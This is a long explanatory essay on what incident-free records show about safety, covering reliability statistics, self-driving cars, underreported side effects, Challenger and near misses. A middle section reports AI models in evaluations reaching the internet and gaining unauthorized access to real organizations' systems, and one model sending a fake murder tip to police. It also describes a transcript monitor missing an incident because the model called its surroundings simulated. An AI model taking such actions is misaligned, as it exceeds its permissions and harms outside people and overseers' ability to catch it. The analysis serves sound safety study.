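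But tests are often not independent. A self-driving car that enters a snowstorm may make several mistakes in a row, and a program may keep failing after one error has corrupted its memory. Successes can cluster too, if all the tests happen to be easy or if the procedure for spotting failures doesn't work. Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by adding one more unknown, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If that chance is the same as the ordinary failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is 100%, the software either passes every test or fails every one. Such software could have an unacceptable failure rate of one in 10,000 and still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

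A simplified version with invented proportions shows what follows. The assessor considers three possibilities:

- Good software, which fails once in 100,000 independent tests (75% likely at the start).
- Bad software, which fails once in 10,000 independent tests (24%).
- Bad software with the same failure rate, but tested in such a way that every result repeats the first (1%).

The table gives the assessor's confidence that the software is good.

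| Tests so far | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87.3% | 43.5% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 33.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

At first, clean tests raise confidence in the software, because bad software would probably have failed. After 50,000 clean tests, bad software is almost ruled out. Beyond that, a longer clean record increasingly suggests that the tests are repeats of one another. Software that fails once in 100,000 tests should fail about ten times in a million, and the chance of it not failing at all is less than one in 20,000. Repeated tests would produce the same clean record almost every time. Repetition therefore becomes by far the most likely explanation, even if it began with a 1% chance.

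A single failure among the passes rules out the third possibility, that every result repeats the first. The assessor then only has to tell good software from ordinary bad software, and more successes do that quickly. Early on, the failure still lowers the assessor's confidence, as the first row shows. But by 100,000 tests, the assessor is more confident with one failure than with none.

In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao prove results of this kind for their full model. The full model also includes weaker clustering, which a single failure can't rule out, so confidence recovers much more slowly after a failure than in the table. If the assessor's suspicion of clustering is at least as strong as their initial confidence in the software, isolated failures reduce their conservative confidence to zero, and no number of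 later successes can restore it.

The fall in the middle column depends on assuming that the good software has a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000. Better software might well survive a million tests, and an assessor with grounds to believe the software was that good would not lose confidence. Salako and Zhao accept this. They show that if the software may have no faults at all, as with a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, a clean record never lowers confidence, though it eventually stops raising it. If the 75% in the example stood for faultless software, confidence would level off at 98.7%, because faultless software and tests that can't reveal a fault produce the same clean record.

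If an agent has passed 100,000 of a company's prompt injection tests, it may be resistant to these attacks, or the tests may be unable to detect its weaknesses. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but the company could run the same tests on an agent it knows to be weak. If that agent also passes, something is wrong with the tests.

Even when tests are independent, incomplete knowledge of the prior makes a large difference. Researchers had already used the conservative method to forecast future performance as well as to bound the failure rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found a general solution for the worst-case forecast, whether or not the record contains failures. They asked how many clean uses would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean.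 With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and looked for the worst prior that matched. The number of clean uses required rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. An assessor who can defend only those broad beliefs therefore needs roughly ten times as much evidence as one who accepts the whole prior. Because this model assumes that the tests are independent, a failure always lowers confidence.

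### Self-driving cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, asked whether test driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. Human drivers were the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance a car would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

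3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover the required distance. The American traffic death rate was higher in 2024, at about 1.20 per 100 million miles, which would shorten the required distance to 250 million miles.

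A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Developers can instead accept that some deaths will happen and estimate the rate from them, but that takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars.

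Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list discussion that Chambers (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He questioned why the calculation used only 100 cars. By his arithmetic, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass use, when there is no fleet that large. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. Mass use can eventually supply the evidence, but people on the roads bear the risk in the meantime.

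By the end of June 2026, cars run by the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the distance in the 2016 calculation. This doesn't mean they have passed that test. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't establish that the miles were free of deaths. The national rate also includes freeways, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only the kinds of street its cars used. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison of death rates, whatever Waymo's own number is.

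The evidence is much stronger for more common kinds of crash. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or a death. Its cars had three, or 95% fewer. If their true rate were even a fifth of the human rate, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be about 0.3%. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had. These comparisons count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

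The figures for individual cities show why mileage matters. In three cities, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, so the company reports a 100% reduction in each. The last two columns below come from applying the rule of three to its data.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 30% |
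| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 158% |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes over such a short distance, so the record there could not rule out a higher serious-crash rate than theirs. The confidence intervals Waymo publishes alongside its percentages matter most where the crash count is zero.

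The comparison with human drivers relies on Waymo's own data, but the data come from crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and Waymo publishes enough detail for others to check its results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and locations, using a method they describe in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo also adjusts the figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

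Waymo's confidence intervals rest on the assumption that crashes are independent. But the cars share software, so one fault could affect many of them on the same day, unlike one person's bad driving. If crashes cluster like this, the intervals are too narrow.

The cars' future driving may also differ from their past driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The overall percentages are averages for the driving the cars have done so far. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. On roads where rear-end crashes are more common, the overall benefit could be smaller even if the cars drove as they do now.

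The software will change as well. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that any change to a product's code, or to the neural networks inside it, makes its past safe hours worthless as evidence. His example is a single faulty firewall rule that took down a large part of the internet in 2019. Taken literally, his argument would mean that nobody could learn from experience with any product that receives updates. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements, each with its own long record, can build justified trust, provided that engineers understand how the changed part affects the rest. Those effects are harder to understand in software than in most machinery, and in some large systems repairs eventually do as much harm as good. So Waymo's 271 million miles are evidence that its next version is safe only to the extent that engineers have separate reasons to believe the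 new version is no worse than the old.

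## Could incidents have happened without being recorded?

Other people can check Waymo's crash counts because a regulator requires the company to report crashes. Few clean records are backed by a similar requirement, yet the bounds so far assumed that the person keeping the record would notice every incident. Adjusting the formula to allow for missed incidents is easy, but estimating the fraction that would be noticed is much harder.

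### A bound that allows for missed incidents

Let *p* be the chance that a practice fails on a test occasion, and *d* the detection probability. A test occasion produces a recorded incident with probability p × d, so the chance of n test occasions with nothing recorded is (1 − pd)^n. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives pd ≈ 3/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

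Suppose the developer whose agent met hostile text 20 times would have noticed only half of all incidents. The formula then gives a bound of 30%, and the exact calculation gives 28%, twice the earlier bound of 14%. The table shows exact bounds for other cases.

| Detection probability | 20 test occasions | 100 test occasions | 1,000 test occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 28% | 6% | 0.6% |
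| 10% | no bound | 30% | 3% |
| 1% | no bound | no bound | 30% |

"No bound" means the record can't rule out even an agent that fails every time. If the developer notices one incident in ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 encounters with such an agent would produce no recorded incidents.

According to the formula, a longer record can make up for poor detection. If d halves, twice as many test occasions give the same bound. But this works only if each incident is detected independently of the others. The developer's 50% might instead be the probability that the agent's activity log works at all, in which case the log shows either every incident or none. Any agent, however weak, then has at least a 50% chance of a clean record, and no number of runs can reduce that chance to 5%.

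The developer can't estimate d from the record either and has to measure it some other way, because p and d affect the record only through their product. An agent that fails in 10% of encounters, with one failure in ten noticed, produces as many recorded incidents as an agent that fails in 1% of encounters with every failure noticed.

### Planting known cases

The most direct way to estimate d is to create some cases on purpose and count how many are noticed. The developer could have the agent send a dummy password to an outside address 20 times, without warning whoever watches the logs. If that person notices ten of the 20, the best estimate of d is 50%. But because the sample is small, d could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If it were 27%, the bound on the agent's failure rate would be 51% instead of 28%.

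In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known bugs to a program and using the share that testers find to estimate the share of real bugs they find. Security agencies test screeners in a similar way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. With detection that poor, a day on which screeners found no weapons was very weak evidence that nobody had carried one.

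Planted cases need to be about as hard to notice as real ones. A dummy password sent in plain text is easier to spot than one that an attacker has disguised, so the developer may find a larger share of planted thefts than of real ones.

Another method is to search the same records twice, in different ways. If the second search finds nine of the ten incidents that the first one found, it is probably finding about 90% of all incidents. This estimate will be too high if both searches miss the same kind of incident.

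### Anthropic searches its old records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic searched for similar incidents in cybersecurity evaluations it had already run. In these evaluations, a model tries to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

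*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began a review of 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. The incidents involved six runs in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organization. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests had known that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

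The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so for about three months the record showed no incidents when at least one had happened. Anthropic contacted the three affected organizations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic checks removed a malicious package about an hour after the model published it, but Anthropic still learned of the incident only through its own review.

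Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why detection had been so poor. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. If a company samples one transcript in ten, it has at most a 10% chance of detecting a given incident, however good the review is. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms in a separate system for checking the environments in which Anthropic trains its models.

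In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the July search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January in a single run of an early version of an older model. Nobody had noticed it for about seven months. The search missed the incident because it left out the whole set, much as a broken log would miss events, so searching the other transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

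Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four known incidents served as a check on the wider search, which found all of them. That is encouraging, but with only four cases, a search that misses half of all incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same partner, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find. Even so, the wider search is much better evidence than the lack of reports before July.

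Anthropic also used three of the incidents to test a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor would probably have missed one of them. In that run, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, it flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught another incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had done.

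Detection therefore varied between incidents and was worst for the one that concerned Anthropic most. The formula above uses the same d for every incident. If serious incidents are harder to notice than others, using an average d makes the bound on serious incidents too low.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, but that counts every run in which a model *could have* obtained internet access. A run tested whether the model would stay out of strangers' systems only if a connection was open and the model had some reason to look beyond the mock network, such as being unable to reach its intended target. The models failed 10% of these tests if 60 runs met both conditions, and 0.01% if 60,000 did.

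In the wider search, the rate was seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, most of which could never have contained an incident of this kind, and not because the models had become safer.

The numerator is unreliable too. It includes only the runs that Anthropic found, and four of the original six are closer to one observation than to four, because they were repeats of one test in which the same model attacked the same company.

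The figures are very different where a connection was certain to be open. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access during its own tests, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic also built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of that test, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

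Unlike the figure of one in 23,500, these percentages describe what the models do when the danger is present. But they are not failure rates for ordinary use either. Anthropic warns that they are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice.

### A false tip to the police

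The wider search was for incidents as serious as the four already known. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some that the company considered much less serious. Among other things, its models had used a software flaw to run commands on a server and had obtained data that was meant to require a fee. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

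In one of them, a small Claude model sent a fake tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia. On 18 July, the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the murder. It wrote that it might have information about the case and submitted the form. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

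The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched their records after Anthropic called and found it marked as spam and never forwarded to an officer. The spam filter had kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it had also made it less likely that anyone would ask where the tip came from. A safeguard that limits harm can lower the probability of detecting an incident, because people seldom investigate something that caused them no trouble.

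Delays like this one give the latest part of a record a lower detection probability than the older part. Someone who reviewed the model's tests on 1 September, for example, would have counted the July run as clean. If incidents typically take three months to come to light, it would be sensible to leave the last three months out of n, or at least to give them a lower d.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch" such behaviour. A long period without recorded incidents would not meet that condition, because it would not show that the monitoring works.

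### Side effects and road deaths

After regulators approve a drug, they rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared these reports with a fuller count from another source, such as a hospital's own records. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Even in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

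The share of side effects that went unreported varied too much between studies to give a single correction factor. In half of the studies it was between 82% and 98%, so the share reported ranged from 18% down to 2%, a ninefold difference. Alatawi and Hansen (2017) compared the number of reports to the American drug regulator with the number they expected from other research, and also found that the share reported varied widely between drugs and between reactions.

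Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and the regulator receives no report of a serious reaction. The upper bound on the risk is 0.3% if doctors report every serious reaction, but 5% if they report only 6% of them. A clinical trial of the same size that also found no serious reactions would support a bound much closer to 0.3% if nurses asked each patient about symptoms every week.

Doctors may also see the harm without connecting it to the drug. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, but a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis looks the same whether or not a drug caused it. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo. Individual doctors could hardly have discovered the higher risk from their own patients. Similarly, a company may notice that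 someone has used a stolen password without learning that an AI agent leaked it.

Deaths on American roads, by contrast, rarely go unrecorded. Since 1975, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has tried to count every fatal crash on public roads. The count includes anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, and draws on police reports, death certificates and other records that officials have to produce anyway. If it shows no deaths on a stretch of road last year, almost certainly nobody was killed in a crash there.

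For less serious crashes, the agency estimates that drivers don't report about a third of those that cause injuries and about 60% of those that damage only property to the police. The probability of detection therefore depends on the severity of the harm as well as the field, and a road with no recorded crashes may have had several. If a robotaxi company must report every injury and human drivers often don't, the robotaxis will look more dangerous compared with human drivers than they are, unless someone corrects the human figures.

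### What a duty to report changes

If companies notice 60% of incidents and voluntarily report a tenth of those, the detection probability is 6%. A law that made companies report every incident they noticed would raise it to 60%, and a year without reports would then support an upper bound on the incident rate one-tenth as high. The 40% of incidents that nobody notices would still go unrecorded. Reports would also jump in the law's first year even if the practice had become no more dangerous.

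Three recent laws create duties of this kind for software or AI, and each covers only part of what might go wrong.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, including most commercial software. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Because both deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the problem, a manufacturer with poor monitoring can leave problems unreported for a long time without breaking the reporting rule.

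Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. A separate rule gives providers of AI systems in sensitive uses, which the Act classes as high-risk, at most 15 days to report in most cases. That rule was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, in some cases until August 2028. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure.

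Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. A developer would probably not have to report that a model copied a few hundred rows from a stranger's database, as one did in the incidents Anthropic found in July, or that a false tip ended up in a spam folder.

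A lack of reports to California therefore shows only that developers have discovered nothing that fits the definition, or that they have broken the law. Without a legal duty to report, it would show even less. The public also learns less than the state, because the reports are confidential and the law provides only for anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### When nobody would be left to record the failure

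In the most extreme case, an incident would kill everyone who could have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this distorts estimates of the risk of human extinction from events such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. People can only observe a past that allowed them to exist, so counting past disasters will underestimate the risk, especially from the deadliest kinds.

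Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain type of disaster had a 50% chance of striking a planet in the past, and a 90% chance of preventing humans from existing if it did. Out of 100 such planets, on average 50 escape the disaster and produce people, and five are struck but still produce people. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, have the disaster in their past, although it struck half of all the planets. If the disaster were deadlier, that percentage would be closer to zero.

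In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that people could never discover a past event that wiped out all life, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias does.

A survey of living drivers would understate the danger of driving without a seat belt, because it would leave out the drivers who died. But a driver who has survived 1,000 unbelted trips can reasonably conclude that a trip does not carry a 50% chance of death. Survival was far more likely if the trips were fairly safe, even though the driver could never have observed their own death. If the same reasoning applies to humanity, its long survival is evidence that extinction-level disasters are rare.

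The driver, however, existed before the first trip and could have worked out the chance of surviving it, whereas nobody could have done so before the disasters of the distant past. Philosophers still disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as something that could have turned out otherwise, and so as evidence about the risk. This question matters less for some disasters because there are other records of them. Asteroids also hit the Moon, where their craters last for billions of years and can be counted whether or not anyone would have survived the impacts.

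## How do near misses and repeated success change people's judgment?

A record without disasters can still contain *near misses*, which are events that almost became an incident, or damaged a safeguard, without causing harm. The American space shuttle had many near misses while flying 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, a part that had been coming back damaged for years failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

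### Damage that became normal

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. But engineers inspecting the boosters after a flight sometimes found that gas had burned away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by). On Challenger's last flight, a joint leaked badly enough to destroy the vehicle.

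In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan explains how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, came to accept this damage. She calls the process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice because earlier departures did no visible harm. The security researcher Johann Rehberger and Simon Willison have since applied the phrase to AI agents.

The engineers responsible for the joint had judged it an acceptable risk before the shuttle ever flew, based on many tests. According to Vaughan, the first flight seemed to confirm this judgment and their view that any trouble with the joint called for a repair, not a new design. The warnings that followed were easy to discount. A flight with damage often came before one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage went beyond anything they had accepted before,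 but in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect to see them again. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like a sign the boosters were working as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the joint was no threat, and people accepted a wider range of damage.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident thought managers and engineers had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan disagrees that they saw themselves as getting away with something. *The Challenger Accident*, from a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, also reports that the centre's engineers had studied the joints carefully and concluded that they were not hazardous. Everyone at NASA knew about the damage, but the officials who reviewed each launch relied on the joint's engineers for data and analysis, and NASA's safety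 staff couldn't run independent tests. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy* because the division of work hid how serious the problem was, even though nobody was keeping it secret.

In 2003, 17 years after the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulating foam pierced the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which disintegrated on its way back to Earth. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports that foam had come loose and struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. At a press conference a few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a similar piece and discounted it as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

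### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the failure rate of a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

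The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger could not show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. By the calculation behind the rule of three, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight. Twenty-four safe flights in a row are 79% likely at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 and almost certain at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by only 1.3 to 1. With Challenger included, it favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, with two losses, or about one in 68 flights.

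Feynman argued that people could have seen the danger before a shuttle was lost. If the failure rate had been the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, he wrote, NASA should have seen only perfect flights. Instead it had seen troubles and near failures, as would be expected at a much higher rate. The O-ring damage was therefore evidence against the managers' figure, but they often treated the flights that survived it as evidence of safety.

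Feynman's best example is a "safety factor of three". On an earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way to the centre of a ring's cross-section. In a test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it all the way to the centre, so officials concluded that they had three times the strength they needed. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Because nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, officials could not rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

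Changing what counts as failure can also make a record look clean. The American aviation regulator treats a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's main engines, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that this definition might work if cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, but he doubted that anyone knew they did.

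### What success does to the next attempt

*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) sets out three theories, in which a success raises, lowers or does not change the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Each theory is right in some circumstances.

Success doesn't change the risk of a practice if the practice and its surroundings stay the same. A player who survives a round of Russian roulette and spins the cylinder again faces the same odds in the next round. When a danger is unfamiliar, a success is some evidence that the risk is probably small, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

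The chance of success rises if people get better with practice or remove faults as they go. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had used each failure to improve the engine. They learn less about what to improve from a flight on which nothing goes wrong.

If people respond to success by cutting safety margins, later success becomes less likely. Starbuck and Milliken call this *fine-tuning* and think it explains the Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both become more confident about the next attempt as successes accumulate. Each cut seems justified because the last one did no harm, so they keep cutting until something breaks.

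A developer could do the same with an AI agent. As an invented example, suppose the agent starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident per run, and the developer drops a precaution after every 100 clean runs, doubling the risk each time. The developer has a 73% chance of completing 500 runs without an incident, and could easily take that clean record as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. But the next 100 runs carry a 27% chance of an incident, compared with 1% for the first 100 and 27% for the first 500 combined. All 500 clean runs had more precautions in place than the developer now uses.

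### Experiments on near misses

Researchers can test how near misses affect judgment by giving some people information about them, withholding it from others, and comparing their decisions. No such comparison is possible for NASA, because nobody can know what it would have decided if the O-rings had never eroded.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager had avoided failure partly by luck but got ratings similar to the successful manager's. Both scored significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. People were judging the outcome, so a manager who narrowly escaped failure faced little criticism and had little reason to change.

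The next experiments tested what people would do themselves. Dillon and Tinsley's published materials show that in one experiment, both groups received data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

This would be reasonable if the near misses had taught them that failure was less likely than they had thought, but Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If so, asking staff to estimate the chance of an accident could miss the change, because their estimate may stay the same while their behaviour becomes riskier.

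Near misses can also make people more careful. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". After the same storm, for instance, a family might remember that their house stood up well or that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre.

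Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the effect. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* describes safety professionals as almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. But Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes related research on floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

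Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon cites a study by Dow and Cutter, which found that this false alarm played only a minor role in whether people ignored the warnings about Hurricane Fran later that year. People facing a real storm have forecasts, neighbours and official advice to consider, which may outweigh their memory of the last storm.

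### Does surviving a near miss count for or against safety?

The National Academy of Engineering calls near misses inherently ambiguous. Something went wrong, which suggests danger, but no accident followed, which suggests that the system can cope. Splitting the risk into two parts shows how to weigh these:

chance of disaster = chance of damage × chance that damage leads to disaster

A near miss raises the estimated chance of a problem and lowers the estimated chance that a problem is fatal. NASA had O-ring data from 23 flights before Challenger's last, and seven of those flights showed damage. Laplace's rule of succession gives an 8/25 chance of damage on the next flight and a 1/9 chance that the damage is fatal, or 3.6% overall. If all 23 flights had come back undamaged, the same method would give 1/25 × 1/2, or 2%. The exact figures depend on the uniform prior, but seven flights that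 returned safely with damage are more worrying than seven that returned without any.

However, someone who already knew how often damage occurred would learn only about the second part, and each damaged flight that came home would give them a small but real reason for reassurance. NASA's engineers were in roughly this position once erosion had become routine. Their growing confidence therefore had some basis, but it depended on the next flight being like the earlier ones.

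Challenger's last flight launched at 31°F, just below freezing, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The night before, engineers worried about the cold had argued for a delay, but the data they discussed came only from flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. In *Challenger*, Cherry uses an analysis by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley to show how looking at only part of the data can hide a trend. All four earlier flights launched below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 launched in warmer weather. The 16 undamaged flights were good evidence that the O-rings worked better in warm weather.

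### Estimating the risk of accidents from near misses

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so counting them can provide evidence about risk long before a disaster does. Engineers call the events and conditions that lead up to accidents *precursors*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyses those above a certain level of severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

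For each precursor, analysts work out what else would have had to go wrong to cause an accident, and how likely that was. For example, if a valve sticks open, and an accident would also require a backup pump to fail (1 in 100) and the operators to misread their instruments (1 in 100), the precursor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident. Analysts then add up these chances and divide by the total operating time to estimate the accident rate.

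Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% a year, which is far too high to be reassuring. But the operators have reported ten precursors, nine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident and one with a 1 in 100 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.0109, so the estimated accident rate is about 0.001% a year. This is a best estimate, not an upper bound, and over 90% of it comes from one event. If the true chance for that event were 1 in 10, the estimate would be about nine times higher.

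The method therefore relies heavily on correct assumptions about what else must go wrong to cause an accident. In the example, multiplying the two chances assumes that the pump and the operators fail independently, but one electrical fault could both stop the pump and disrupt the operators' instruments. Analysts can partly check this assumption against precursor data. If two faults occur together more often than independence predicts, the model is wrong.

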